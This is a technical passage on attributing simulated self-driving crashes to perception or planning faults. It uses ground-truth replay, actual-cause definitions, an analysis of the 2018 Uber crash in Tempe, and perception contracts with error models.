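Correcting the activities, such as "holding" or "riding", brought no improvement. The drop of 0.7 points is only seven images and could be chance. Nushi and colleagues found that one reason for the lack of improvement was the language model, which often could not form a sensible sentence from the corrected words and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". A team that tested only this correction might have concluded that the detector's activity words were good enough.

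Some corrections made captions worse. In one image, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed it, the language model produced a caption about a person because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses. Nushi and colleagues note that this can happen when developers have tuned a later component to compensate for an earlier one's errors. For the same reason, a planner may perform badly when given perfect perception.

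They recommend testing combinations of corrections because of the overdetermined pattern, in which two components can depend on each other so strongly that neither correction helps alone. On average, the captioning system's three components behaved almost additively. Correcting them one at a time gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, or 27.5 in total, against 29.1 for correcting all three together. This average can hide interactions in individual images. A driving stack may be less additive because braking changes the next image the system receives, unlike captioning.

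### What counts as a cause

The but-for test finds two causes in the joint failure and none in the overdetermined one, which seems wrong, since both faults in the overdetermined case are serious. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define "actual cause", the cause of one particular event, in a way that handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of a definition he developed with Judea Pearl. In the newest one, a set of factors is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

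1. The factors and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if the factors had been different and some set of other variables had kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of factors meets the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, it requires values *x*′ and a set of variables *W* such that

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

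*M* is the causal model, *u* is the background situation, φ is the outcome, and *w* is the set of values the variables in *W* actually took. If *W* is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test.

Halpern's main illustration has the same structure as the two driving examples. An arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning strikes a tree. If the forest burns down only when both happen, the match and the lightning are each a cause under all three versions. Likewise, in the joint failure, the broken track and the gentle braking are each a cause of the crash at 6 m/s.

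If either the match or the lightning is enough, the versions give different answers. Under the two older ones, we can suppose that the match was never dropped. The lightning then makes the difference, so it counts as a cause, and so does the match by the same argument. For the overdetermined crash, the same step is to compare only the two runs with the reference planner. The car crashes with real perception and stops with ground truth, so the late detection is a cause. The newest version doesn't allow this step, because the reference planner was not in the car. Under the newest version, the late detection and the weak braking together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

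Some researchers think this is backwards. *What caused what?* (2017) argues that the combination should count as the cause when the fire needs both, and that either one alone should count as the cause when each is enough. The choice affects what the engineer writes in the report, but not the four runs or the repairs that follow from them.

The description of the outcome matters more. Halpern points out that the answer can change if the model includes more detail, such as the intensity of the fire. In the overdetermined example, if the outcome is "hits the vehicle at 12.8 m/s" rather than any collision, each fault passes the but-for test, because correcting either one lowers the impact speed to 6.7 m/s.

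The definition requires a model without feedback, but a driving stack is a closed loop. Giving each variable a time index solves this, because the object list at one moment affects the plan, and the plan affects only later object lists. Halpern mentions time-indexed variables for another example and says they change nothing essential there.

The four verdicts can be the same whether or not the planner's weak braking contributed to the original crash. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Now suppose that perception in the overdetermined example never lists the stopped vehicle, so the car hits it at 15 m/s without braking. With ground truth, the planner brakes too gently and the car still crashes, and only both corrections together prevent the collision. The verdicts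 are the same as before, but the weak braking played no part in the original crash, because the planner never braked. Impact speed distinguishes the two cases. With real perception, switching to the reference planner lowers it from 12.8 to 6.7 m/s if perception lists the vehicle late, but leaves it at 15 m/s if perception never lists it. In the never-listed case, the missed vehicle is the cause under Halpern's newest version and the weak braking is not, provided that the model includes whether the car braked.

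## Finding the moment at which the perception error mattered

The same tracking error can be harmless or cause a crash, depending on when it happens. In the crash at 6 m/s, the tracker loses the stopped vehicle for one frame and reports it as a new object at 0.9 s. If the new track had started at 0.4 s, the car would have begun to brake at 1.4 s with 39 m left. It needs 37.5 m to stop, so it would have stopped 1.5 m short of the vehicle. If the new track had started at 0.5 s, the car would have just touched the vehicle as it came to rest.

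An engineer who has traced a crash to perception still needs to know which frames to look at. This matters most when the detector is a neural network, because developers can retrain it on the frames it got wrong, with correct labels.

### Switching to ground truth partway through

Window replay uses real perception up to a switch time *s* and ground truth from then on. At time *t*, the planner receives

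$$L_s(t) = \begin{cases} \text{the real object list} & \text{if } t < s \\ \text{the ground-truth list} & \text{if } t \ge s \end{cases}$$

Up to the switch, the rerun matches the original drive except for random variation. If the car then avoids the crash, correct perception from time *s* onwards was enough to prevent it with this planner. If the car still crashes, the correction came too late or the cause lies elsewhere. In the running example, the car stops 7.5 m short if the switch happens at or before 0.8 s and crashes at 6 m/s if it happens later, provided the substitute keeps the identity number the tracker was using.

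Wang and colleagues justify their half-second window by arguing that earlier scenes have less influence on the outcome. But half a second before impact, the car in the running example is 3.4 m from the vehicle and already braking as hard as its planner allows, so correct perception from then on does not change the outcome.

### The last correction that still works

Wan and colleagues search for the switch time automatically. For any module except planning, they look for the last message at which switching to correct output would still prevent the violation. Their tool uses binary search. It switches to ground truth halfway through the drive, then searches the later half if the violation disappears and the earlier half if it doesn't.

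The crash at 6 m/s produces 50 object lists, one every 0.1 s from 0 to 4.9 s. The search takes six reruns.

| Ground truth from | Result | Last useful correction lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 s | Crash | 0 and 2.4 s |
| 1.2 s | Crash | 0 and 1.2 s |
| 0.6 s | Stops | 0.6 and 1.2 s |
| 0.9 s | Crash | 0.6 and 0.9 s |
| 0.7 s | Stops | 0.7 and 0.9 s |
| 0.8 s | Stops | 0.8 and 0.9 s |

The search ends at the list sent at 0.8 s, when the tracker lost the vehicle. A drive with 1,200 messages needs only ten or eleven reruns if the failure is consistent. If the failure is intermittent, each step needs repeated runs, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the messages.

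Wan and colleagues choose the last message because perception often makes mistakes about distant objects and corrects them as the car gets closer. An early mistake is excusable if the car could still have recovered from it.

However, each rerun corrects every message after the switch, so the search doesn't show that correcting only the reported message would be enough. The engineer can check this by correcting that message alone. In the running example, restoring the vehicle at 0.8 s keeps the track unbroken, and the car stops. But if a detector misses a pedestrian for three seconds, correcting a single frame will probably not change the outcome.

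For a long-lasting error like that, the search finds the latest time at which correct perception could still prevent the failure. Suppose perception never lists the stopped vehicle. Ground truth from 0.4 s lets the car brake at 1.4 s and stop, while ground truth from 0.5 s is too late. The search therefore returns the message at 0.4 s, although it is no worse than the messages before and after it. If the planner braked at 6 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², the search would return the message at 1.7 s, even though perception had behaved identically.

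For planning errors, Wan and colleagues use a different rule and report the first planned trajectory that violates a driving requirement. The last bad plan is uninformative because no plan can avoid the crash once the car is close to an obstacle. Finding the first violation takes no further reruns, which helps explain why their tool took an average of 2.7 minutes for injected planning faults and 17.2 minutes for perception faults.

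The first plan that fails a check against the stopped vehicle's true position may still be normal. At *t* = 0 in the running example, the planner has not yet confirmed the vehicle and plans to continue at 15 m/s. A 5 s trajectory then passes through the vehicle's true position, so the plan would fail the check. But the planner produces the same plan at *t* = 0 when the track is unbroken and the car stops in time.

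The tool reported a faulty message in 47 of the 48 benchmark cases. Any message that contained the fault counted as correct, which makes the test less demanding than it sounds. If an injected fault affected a hundred messages, reporting any of them was a success, whether or not it was the last one worth correcting. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* still describes linking a failure to one module's output at a specific time step as difficult, even with this tool.

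### Matching moments in two drives

To switch at a particular message, the tool has to find the corresponding moment in the rerun. Message times vary between runs, so Wan and colleagues match messages by the vehicle's position *p*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*. They divide each by a fixed unit and combine the results into a state:

$$\text{State}(p, v, a) = \frac{p}{p_{\text{unit}}}\ \Big\|\ \frac{v}{v_{\text{unit}}}\ \Big\|\ \frac{a}{a_{\text{unit}}}$$

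In their example, the car sends one planning message at position (3 m, 1 m) in the first run and another at (3.1 m, 1.05 m) in the second, with the same velocity and acceleration. Rounding the positions down to multiples of 0.2 m gives both messages the same state. The tool treats them as equivalent because the car probably had similar sensor input at both moments.

This failed in one of the five control cases. Some states from the original run did not occur in the rerun, so the tool reported the message with the most similar state, which was less than 1 s from the faulty ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that random variation between runs caused the error, and that the result may still help a developer who also examines neighbouring messages. But an error of that size can matter, since the harmless restart and the fatal one in the running example are only half a second apart.

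Missing states are expected at higher speeds. At 15 m/s and 10 Hz, the car moves 1.5 m between messages. If position is divided into 0.2 m steps, a rerun with slightly shifted message times has only about a 13% chance of producing a message in any given step. Conversely, a car that waits 30 s at a red light sends 300 messages with the same state, even though a pedestrian may cross the road in that time. Matching by elapsed time, or by the positions of other road users as well, would separate these messages.

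Matching only has to work up to the switch. After that, the corrected car is supposed to move differently.

### What the modules remember

Modules carry information from one message to the next. A tracker stores each object's identity, past positions and estimated velocity, and a planner may store how long an object has been detected and whether it has already decided to brake. When the engineer switches to ground truth, this stored information still reflects the earlier errors.

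How the substitute handles identities at the switch can therefore change the answer. It might continue the tracker's latest identity number, give the object a new number, or send the object's true age, counted from its first detection.

| Switch time | Latest number continued | New number | True age sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | Stops 7.5 m short | Stops 1.5 m short | Stops 7.5 m short |
| 0.8 s | Stops 7.5 m short | Hits at 5.2 m/s | Stops 7.5 m short |
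| 0.9 s | Hits at 6.0 m/s | Hits at 6.0 m/s | Stops 7.5 m short |
| 1.4 s | Hits at 6.0 m/s | Hits at 9.0 m/s | Stops 1.5 m short |

The last useful correction is at 0.8 s, 0.4 s or 1.4 s, depending on the column. The search locates the tracker's mistake only when the correction continues the latest track number. Assigning a new number breaks the track again, and doing so at 1.4 s makes the crash worse than the original. Sending the true age repairs the planner's memory as well as its current input, so the search instead finds the last moment at which the car can still brake in time.

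To save time, an engineer might restore a snapshot of the simulator at the switch time instead of rerunning the drive from the start. The snapshot restores the vehicles' positions but not the driving software's memory, unless the engineer saves that too. Starting with an empty memory has the same effect as giving every object a new number.

The same problem arises when the engineer corrects only a short window and then returns to real perception. If the real tracker was switched off during the window, it has to find every object again. Running the tracker in the background on the new camera images avoids this.

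### When correcting more makes the crash return

Binary search assumes that correcting more messages never hurts. If a switch at time *s* prevents the crash, any earlier switch should prevent it too. This assumption fails if a perception error happened to protect the car from another weakness.

Suppose the car was originally travelling at 18 m/s. Three seconds before the stopped vehicle came into range, perception reported a phantom object, one that did not exist. The planner slowed the car to 15 m/s over one second and kept it at that speed. The tracker then lost the stopped vehicle at 0.8 s, and the car crashed at 6 m/s as before.

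| Ground truth from | Speed at 60 m | Track | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the phantom | 18 m/s | Unbroken | Hits at 8.5 m/s |
| After the phantom, by 0.8 s | 15 m/s | Unbroken | Stops 7.5 m short |
| 0.9 s or later | 15 m/s | Broken | Hits at 6.0 m/s |

Without the phantom, the car covers 18 m before it starts to brake, so it has 42 m left but needs 54 m to stop. Its impact speed is about 8.5 m/s, since *v*² = 18² − 2 × 3 × 42 = 72.

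If an engineer replaces perception with ground truth for the whole drive, the car still crashes and the engineer attributes the crash to planning, but if only the later frames are corrected, the car stops and the engineer attributes the crash to perception. Both reruns are valid, but they test different things. The full replay shows that this planner cannot handle the scene at 18 m/s. The partial replay shows that once the car was doing 15 m/s, correct perception would have prevented the actual crash.

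Binary search can miss the safe switch times. If the recording starts 20 s before the stopped vehicle comes into range, the first rerun switches to ground truth about 7.6 s before that point. This removes the phantom, so the car crashes and the search continues among earlier messages. Each rerun after that also removes the phantom, so the search ends at the first message. Testing a switch every second across the whole drive would take about 25 reruns, but it would reveal the safe interval. The engineer can then use binary search to locate the interval's later edge more precisely.

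### Errors recorded from another position

Reusing recorded perception errors and correcting only the suspect frame works until the correction changes the car's motion. In the running example, an unbroken track makes the car brake from 1.0 s, and its distance from the stopped vehicle soon differs from that in the original run.

| Time | Distance left, original run | Distance left, unbroken track |
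|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 45.0 m | 45.0 m |
| 2.0 s | 30.0 m | 31.5 m |
| 3.0 s | 16.8 m | 21.0 m |
| 4.0 s | 6.6 m | 13.5 m |

Replaying the recorded object list with positions relative to the car introduces an error that did not come from perception. At 4.0 s, the planner receives a distance of 6.6 m when the true distance is 13.5 m.

Adding the recorded error to the new true position is better, but the error may no longer fit the scene. Suppose the detector missed the vehicle at 4.0 s because the vehicle was 6.6 m away and filled most of the image. The detector might recognize the same vehicle from 13.5 m. The recording also ends with the crash at 4.9 s, while the corrected car keeps moving until 6.0 s, so the engineer has no recorded errors for the last 1.1 s.

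Running real perception on newly rendered images solves both problems, because its errors then depend on where the car is now. If that is too slow, an error model can generate errors for the new positions. Recorded errors remain usable for a short time after the plan changes. With an extra 3 m/s² of braking, the car is about 0.4 m behind its position in the original run after half a second, and 1.5 m behind after one second.

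### Other road users

Suppose another car follows the automated car at 15 m/s, 15 m behind. In the original run, the automated car hits the stopped vehicle before the other car catches up. In the corrected rerun, the automated car brakes 0.9 s earlier. If the other car is scripted never to slow down, it hits the automated car from behind at 4.2 s, with a speed difference of 9.5 m/s.

A simulated driver who reacts after 0.8 s and brakes just as hard stops 3 m behind the other car, but one who reacts after 1.0 s just touches it. The result now depends on the driver model as well as on perception.

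Other road users' reactions can also hide a fault. If a driver at a junction sees the automated car slow down and decides to wait, the crash may disappear even though the correction alone wouldn't have prevented it. The engineer can run the corrected scenario once with the other road users on their original paths and once with them free to react. If the crash disappears only when they can react, their reactions helped prevent it. If a new crash appears only when they keep to their original paths, those paths may be unrealistic.

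### The Tempe crash

The NTSB's timeline of the 2018 Uber crash lists each change in the pedestrian's classification and predicted path. The last column below gives the constant braking needed from each moment to stop before the point of impact, roughly calculated from the timeline's speeds and distances.

| Before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
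| 5.2 s | Unknown | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.1 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path | About 7 m/s² |
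| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | About 8.5 m/s² |

When the software briefly kept the same classification, it used the tracking history gathered since the last change, but it also assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane travel along it. At 1.5 s before impact, it planned to steer around the woman on the right. By 1.2 s, she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked.

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 s. From about 20 m/s, it needed roughly 42 m to stop. To stop in time, it would have needed a correct prediction by about 2.2 s before impact, assuming it responded at once. Wan and colleagues search for this kind of moment. They use the crash as an example and argue that consistent recognition from some point onwards could have prevented it, but their benchmark doesn't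 include the crash.

The NTSB's description makes some corrections more promising than others.

| Correction | Likely effect | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Classify her as a pedestrian throughout | The software could predict a crossing from her measured velocity | It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk |
| Keep one wrong class throughout | Her tracking history survives | The software might still predict that she would move along the lane |
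| Keep the history when the class changes | Her movement across the road remains available | The assumption about her goal might still outweigh it |
| Remove only the one-second delay in braking | A gradual slowdown starts earlier | The software did not brake hard if it could not avoid the crash |
| Remove the delay and allow hard braking in any case | A slower impact | Probably too late to stop |

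With the last correction, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39 mph, according to a rough calculation. Uber later allowed braking to increase faster, by up to 20 m/s² per second, which would lower the impact speed to about 25 mph. Both estimates assume that the pedestrian would still have been in the car's path.

The changing classifications were a perception error, but discarding the history was a design choice in the software's path prediction. If either stable classifications or a retained history would have prevented the crash on its own, it was a joint failure like the one in the running example. Testing this would require rerunning the crash with each change made separately, and neither Volvo's simulation nor Uber's made only one of these changes.

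Volvo's simulation also assumed that the pedestrian kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo's emergency braking would have started 1.4 s before the original impact, and in the 17 variations without a collision, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the video from the car, she looks towards it about one second before impact. If she had stopped then, she might have remained in its path.

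Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version included the changes to path prediction and emergency braking, along with others. Uber reported that the new software would have recognized the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and started to brake more than 4 s before it. Recorded sensor data can support these claims because the car's motion is unchanged until the software first brakes. After that, the recording shows the road from positions the car would no longer have been in. It is still plausible that the car would have avoided the pedestrian, because from 4 s before impact, braking at only about 2.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time, provided that the software continued to track her.

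## Deciding which perception errors the planner should tolerate

Ground-truth replay can show that a broken track led to a crash instead of a safe stop, but not that perception was to blame, because blame depends on what the company required of each module. If the company never required the tracker to keep its tracks unbroken, the tracker still met its specification when it broke one.

A company can set these requirements in a perception contract, which states in writing the perception errors that the planner must handle safely. The table shows how three possible contracts apply to the crash at 6 m/s, a joint failure that either an unbroken track or harder braking would have prevented.

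| Perception's obligation | Planner's obligation | Module in breach |
|---|---|---|
| No object disappears for more than one frame, but it may return with a new identity | Avoid a collision | Planning |
| No track breaks while the object is within 52.5 m | Avoid a collision if perception meets its obligation | Perception |
| No object disappears for more than one frame, but it may return with a new identity | Brake at 3 m/s² once a track is 1.0 s old | Neither |

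The drive and all the reruns are identical in the three cases. Under the last contract, both modules meet their specifications and the car still crashes, so the mistake is in the contract. Requiring the planner to avoid the collision is therefore safer than prescribing a braking rule.

### Working out which track breaks are dangerous

The 52.5 m is the 37.5 m the car needs to stop plus the 15 m it covers while the planner waits for a track to reach 1.0 s. Since braking must start by *t* = 1.5 s, the last track must start before 0.5 s, while the vehicle is still more than 52.5 m away. For a speed *v*, a deceleration *a* and a waiting time *T*, this distance is

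$$D = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vT$$

| Speed | *D* with the car's own planner (3 m/s²) | *D* with the reference planner (6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 26.7 m | 18.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 52.5 m | 33.8 m |
| 18 m/s | 72.0 m | 45.0 m |

Perception first reports the stopped vehicle at 60 m. Above about 16.2 m/s, the car's own planner has a *D* of more than 60 m, so even flawless tracking cannot prevent a crash. Either the sensors need a longer range or the planner has to change.

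Suppose the company instead chooses a contract that allows one-frame gaps. The worst moment for a gap is just before the planner would brake. If the vehicle disappears at 0.9 s and returns as a new object at 1.0 s, braking starts at 2.0 s with 30 m left, and the car must decelerate at 3.75 m/s² to stop. A second gap at 1.9 s raises the required deceleration to 7.5 m/s², and after a third at 2.9 s the car reaches the vehicle without braking. A contract that allows gaps must therefore also limit how often they occur.

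The planner could avoid most of this by adding up the time an object has been detected in the same place, whatever its identity number. Each missed frame would then delay braking by only 0.1 s, and the car could still stop 1.5 m short after four missed frames.

### How many missed detections a car can survive

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does a similar calculation for a lidar detector. It defines a hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In the paper's example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 11.1 m/s. The car normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. If the software stops detecting the stopped vehicle, the car stops braking and may accelerate.

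In a physical model and simulations, the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 s, or five frames at ten frames per second, and begins 19.65 m from the vehicle. The tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector must miss at least 14 frames to cause a crash. If the crash at 6 m/s began with one missed detection, a tracker with this much memory would have prevented it. A contract therefore has to specify whether it covers the detector's output or the tracker's.

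The limit of 14 missed frames also depends on how hard the car brakes. With emergency braking of 8 m/s², the same calculation gives a shortest dangerous interruption of about 0.93 s, or 19 missed frames.

Salay and colleagues then estimate how often 14 misses would occur. On recorded street scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. They add a margin for sampling error and conclude that at most about one approach in 10,000 would contain 14 misses. Although the detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, they account for 89% of this estimate because the test included only 67 crowded frames, which makes their margin wide.

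The estimate assumes that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues admit is wrong for unusual cars. If the detector never recognized 5% of cars and always recognized the rest, it would still miss the car in about 5% of frames, but one approach in 20 would be dangerous.

### Two conditions for a contract

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, define contracts formally. The idea is to accept any perception error after which the vehicle still stays within a set of safe states. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two conditions compactly. In slightly simplified notation, they are

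$$\text{Conformance:}\quad h(x, e) \in M(x)$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R \ \text{ for every } y \in M(x)$$

The true state is *x*, *e* stands for environmental conditions such as fog, and *h*(*x*, *e*) is the output of perception. *M*(*x*) is the set of outputs the contract allows in that state, *g* is the controller's response, *f* gives the next state, and *R* is the set of safe states. Both conditions must hold for every state in *R* and every *e* the contract covers.

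The perception team is responsible for conformance and the planning team for correctness. If both hold and the car starts in *R*, it never leaves *R*. A crash therefore means that conformance or correctness failed, the model *f* was wrong (for example, the road was wetter than modeled), or the conditions were outside the contract.

In the running example, *R* contains the states in which the car can still stop if the current track survives. When the new track starts at 0.9 s, the car needs more than 52.5 m to stop but has 46.5 m, so it leaves *R* four seconds before impact. The position reported at that moment may be perfectly accurate, so the contract can detect the problem only if the engineer includes the track's age in the state *x*.

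Testers can only check conformance by experiment, because nobody can list every image a camera might produce. Astorga and colleagues built contracts for a lane-following car from 24,144 simulated images, grouped into 40 regions by the car's position and heading. They first required every step to bring the car closer to the centre of the lane and into better alignment with it. In 18 regions, some perception outputs led the car to violate this rule, partly because even a tiny error can place an almost centred car on the wrong side of the line. When they relaxed the rule for cars already close to the centre and well aligned, the number of regions with violations fell to 10. Perception was the same in both tests, so the unnecessarily strict rule accounted for almost half of the original 18.

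### Whether the breach mattered

A module can break its contract without causing a crash. In one scene that Astorga and colleagues describe, the software recognizes only two lanes of a three-lane road and keeps the car on a poor heading. This is harmless at low speed but not at high speed. Because the contract has to hold at every speed it covers, the output breaches it even when the car is moving slowly.

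To assign responsibility for a particular crash, the engineer therefore has to combine the contract with the but-for test:

1. Check whether perception's output stayed within the contract. If it did, the planner is responsible, provided that the contract obliges it to avoid the crash.
2. If it didn't, replace only the output that broke the contract with output the contract allows, and rerun the scenario. Repeat this with several allowed outputs, including the worst.
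3. If every rerun is safe, the breach was necessary for the crash and perception is responsible. If some reruns still crash, the planner also failed to handle errors it was obliged to handle.

This test uses the worst permitted input, whereas ordinary ground-truth replay uses perfect input. The contract that forbids track breaks within 52.5 m still allows one at 0.4 s. The car stops in time even with that break, so the planner tolerates the errors it is required to tolerate, and perception is responsible for the crash.

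### What tests with perfect input miss

Testing a planner with perfect input cannot show whether it tolerates the perception errors that its contract requires it to handle. Wong and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated perception also shows how many collisions such tests miss. Besides the planner that had learned from human driving, they tested a simple adaptive cruise control that follows the car ahead.

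The table shows the share of collisions with real perception that also occurred with simulated output. The false collisions, which occurred only with simulated output, can be derived from the published overlap between the two sets.

| Simulated output | Learned planner: collisions reproduced | False collisions per 100 real | Cruise control: collisions reproduced | False collisions per 100 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
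| Perfect | 58.2% | 10 | 32.4% | Unclear |
| Realistic errors from a neural network | 74.3% | 14 | 74.1% | 21 |
| Random errors | 92.7% | 169 | 96.7% | 165 |

The published figures for cruise control with perfect input contradict each other. The overlap is listed as 52.9%, but it cannot be larger than the share of collisions reproduced, which is listed as 32.4%. The 32.4% may therefore be wrong.

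Testing with perfect input missed 42% of the learned planner's collisions. Not all of these reveal a planner weakness, because no planner can avoid a pedestrian who never appears on the object list. The perception system was also probably less reliable than one in a finished car. Wong and colleagues ran it without tracking and kept detections of any confidence. In validation scenes, it found 94% of vehicles but only 62% of cyclists.

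Random errors reproduced nearly all the real collisions but added many false ones. An engineer who relied on random errors might blame the planner for crashes that real perception errors would never cause.

### Errors that look harmless

A planner can also fail when perception appears to be excellent. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for perception errors that score well on standard measures but still cause a crash. They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. The search has three steps:

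1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole drive and see whether the car hits it.
2. If it does, shorten the gap as far as possible while the car still crashes.
3. Replace missed detections at random with detections that are slightly out of place, and keep a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes.

The table shows the results when the score included a penalty for long gaps. The last column gives the standard detection score without this penalty, where 1 is perfect.

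| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes another | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Following a vehicle at constant speed | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |

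Most of these error sequences scored better than the real detector did on 99% of held-out recordings. The errors cluster when the car is close to the other vehicle. Some shift that vehicle's reported position a little at a time, which misleads the tracker.

Under a contract that required only a score of 0.9, the planner would be responsible for four of the five crashes. That seems unreasonable, because an average over a whole drive doesn't show when the errors happened. The measure that Salay and colleagues propose suits a contract better, because it counts only errors that could contribute to a specific hazard, such as missing the car directly ahead.

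It is hard to say how often such crashes would happen on the road. Sadeghi and colleagues had already adjusted the driving software until it had no collisions in 100 runs of each scenario with typical random errors, but the true failure rate for each scenario could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). But small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so each failure needs a fairly specific sequence of errors. The researchers conclude that nobody can currently calculate the total probability of all such sequences.

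### Perception error models

The typical errors in those 100 runs came from a perception error model, a program that predicts what perception would report for a given true scene. To build one, developers run the real detector on labelled recordings and match its output to the true objects. They then train the model to predict from an object's true state whether the detector will find it and how far off the reported position will be. In simulation, the model converts the correct object list into an imperfect one.

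Unlike recorded errors, the model's errors still fit the scene after a correction changes the car's path. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason why Five AI, a British developer of driving software, uses such models. Simulating light and sensors in detail takes a lot of computation, while a simple simulation of objects on a map leaves out too much of how real perception behaves.

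The model has to reproduce how errors persist over time. If a detector misses 5% of frames independently, the chance that it misses five particular frames in a row is about one in three million. If each miss has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, that chance rises to about 2%, although the detector still misses 5% of frames overall. A model that draws each frame's errors independently can therefore make a planner seem much safer than it is.

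With an error model, the engineer can also measure how often the car crashes at different error levels. Suppose the tracker assigns the stopped vehicle a new identity with a fixed probability in each frame. The next table gives the probability of a crash at 15 m/s when both planners wait until a track is 1.0 s old.

| Chance of a new identity per frame | Car's own planner (3 m/s²) | Reference planner (6 m/s²) |
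|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 11.8% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 51.2% | 16.9% |

If the company accepts a crash in at most 1% of these simulated approaches, the tracker may change the object's identity in about 0.17% of frames with the car's own planner and in just under 3% with the reference planner. Doubling the braking limit lets the tracker make about 17 times as many errors. The two teams can use these figures to weigh better tracking against harder braking, which they couldn't do with yes-or-no verdicts.

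A contract that sets only an error rate does not determine which team was responsible for a single crash. A tracker that changes identities in 0.1% of frames meets a limit of 0.17%, but one of those changes may still cause a crash. The planner may also have met its target of crashing in no more than 1% of approaches. If both teams met their limits, the crash is part of the risk the company accepted when it set them.

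### Contracts that favour one team

The planning team might try to write a contract that requires unbroken tracks at every distance, and the perception team might want one that lets it lose any object at any time.

The two conditions rule out such extremes. If the real tracker regularly breaks tracks, recordings will show that it doesn't conform to the planning team's contract. If the perception team's contract allows unlimited gaps, nobody can show that the planner is safe under it. Several contracts between these extremes may meet both conditions, and choosing one is a design decision. If no contract meets both, the current system is unsafe, and replay cannot show which team should change its module.

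A contract generated by a program can still be biased against perception. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write contracts for neural networks by hand, so their program generates them from perception data and the existing controller, which it treats as fixed. If the controller brakes weakly, the program has to produce a stricter contract for perception, much as the running example requires unbroken tracks from 52.5 m instead of 33.8 m. Salay and colleagues likewise assume that the rest of the system works as designed, so a planner's weaknesses become requirements for perception. Deriving the contract from an agreed reference planner reduces this bias.

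The engineer can also test whether the planning side could reasonably tolerate more. Miao and colleagues took 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors made the car unsafe. They added a module that estimates which true states could have produced the current perception output and makes the controller act on the most dangerous of them. This kept the car safe in 33 scenarios and lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8%. In those 33, the perception output was good enough to drive safely if interpreted cautiously. That supports a contract that requires the planning side to tolerate such errors, although the added module, unlike the original controller, had learned from data about perception's errors. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 scenarios may have remained unsafe because the learned model did not cover all of perception's actual errors. *Learning-based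 Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly uses a learned model to estimate the possible error in each perception output so that later modules can allow for it.

Agreeing on the contract before the falsifier runs makes it harder to tailor the wording to a particular crash. If a crash exposes a gap, the teams can revise the contract for future versions but should still judge that crash by the old one.

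The contract should also state when it applies. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) builds contracts for an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, and its method can identify conditions, such as a low sun, that may make the system unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) extends the idea to finding the range of conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable. If a car crashes in low sun and its contract excludes low sun, both modules may have satisfied the contract, and the engineer has to ask why the car was driving itself in those conditions.

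## Telling a perception fault from a simulator artefact

The detector may fail in simulation only because the simulated image is unrealistic. Suppose in the crash at 6 m/s, the simulator draws distant vehicles with a coarse model and switches to a detailed one at 48 m. For one frame the vehicle's rear is blurred, the detector misses it, and the tracker loses the track at 0.8 s. Perfect tracking prevents the crash, so the but-for test attributes the crash to perception. But real vehicles don't change shape at 48 m, so the perception team would be repairing a fault that might never appear on a road.

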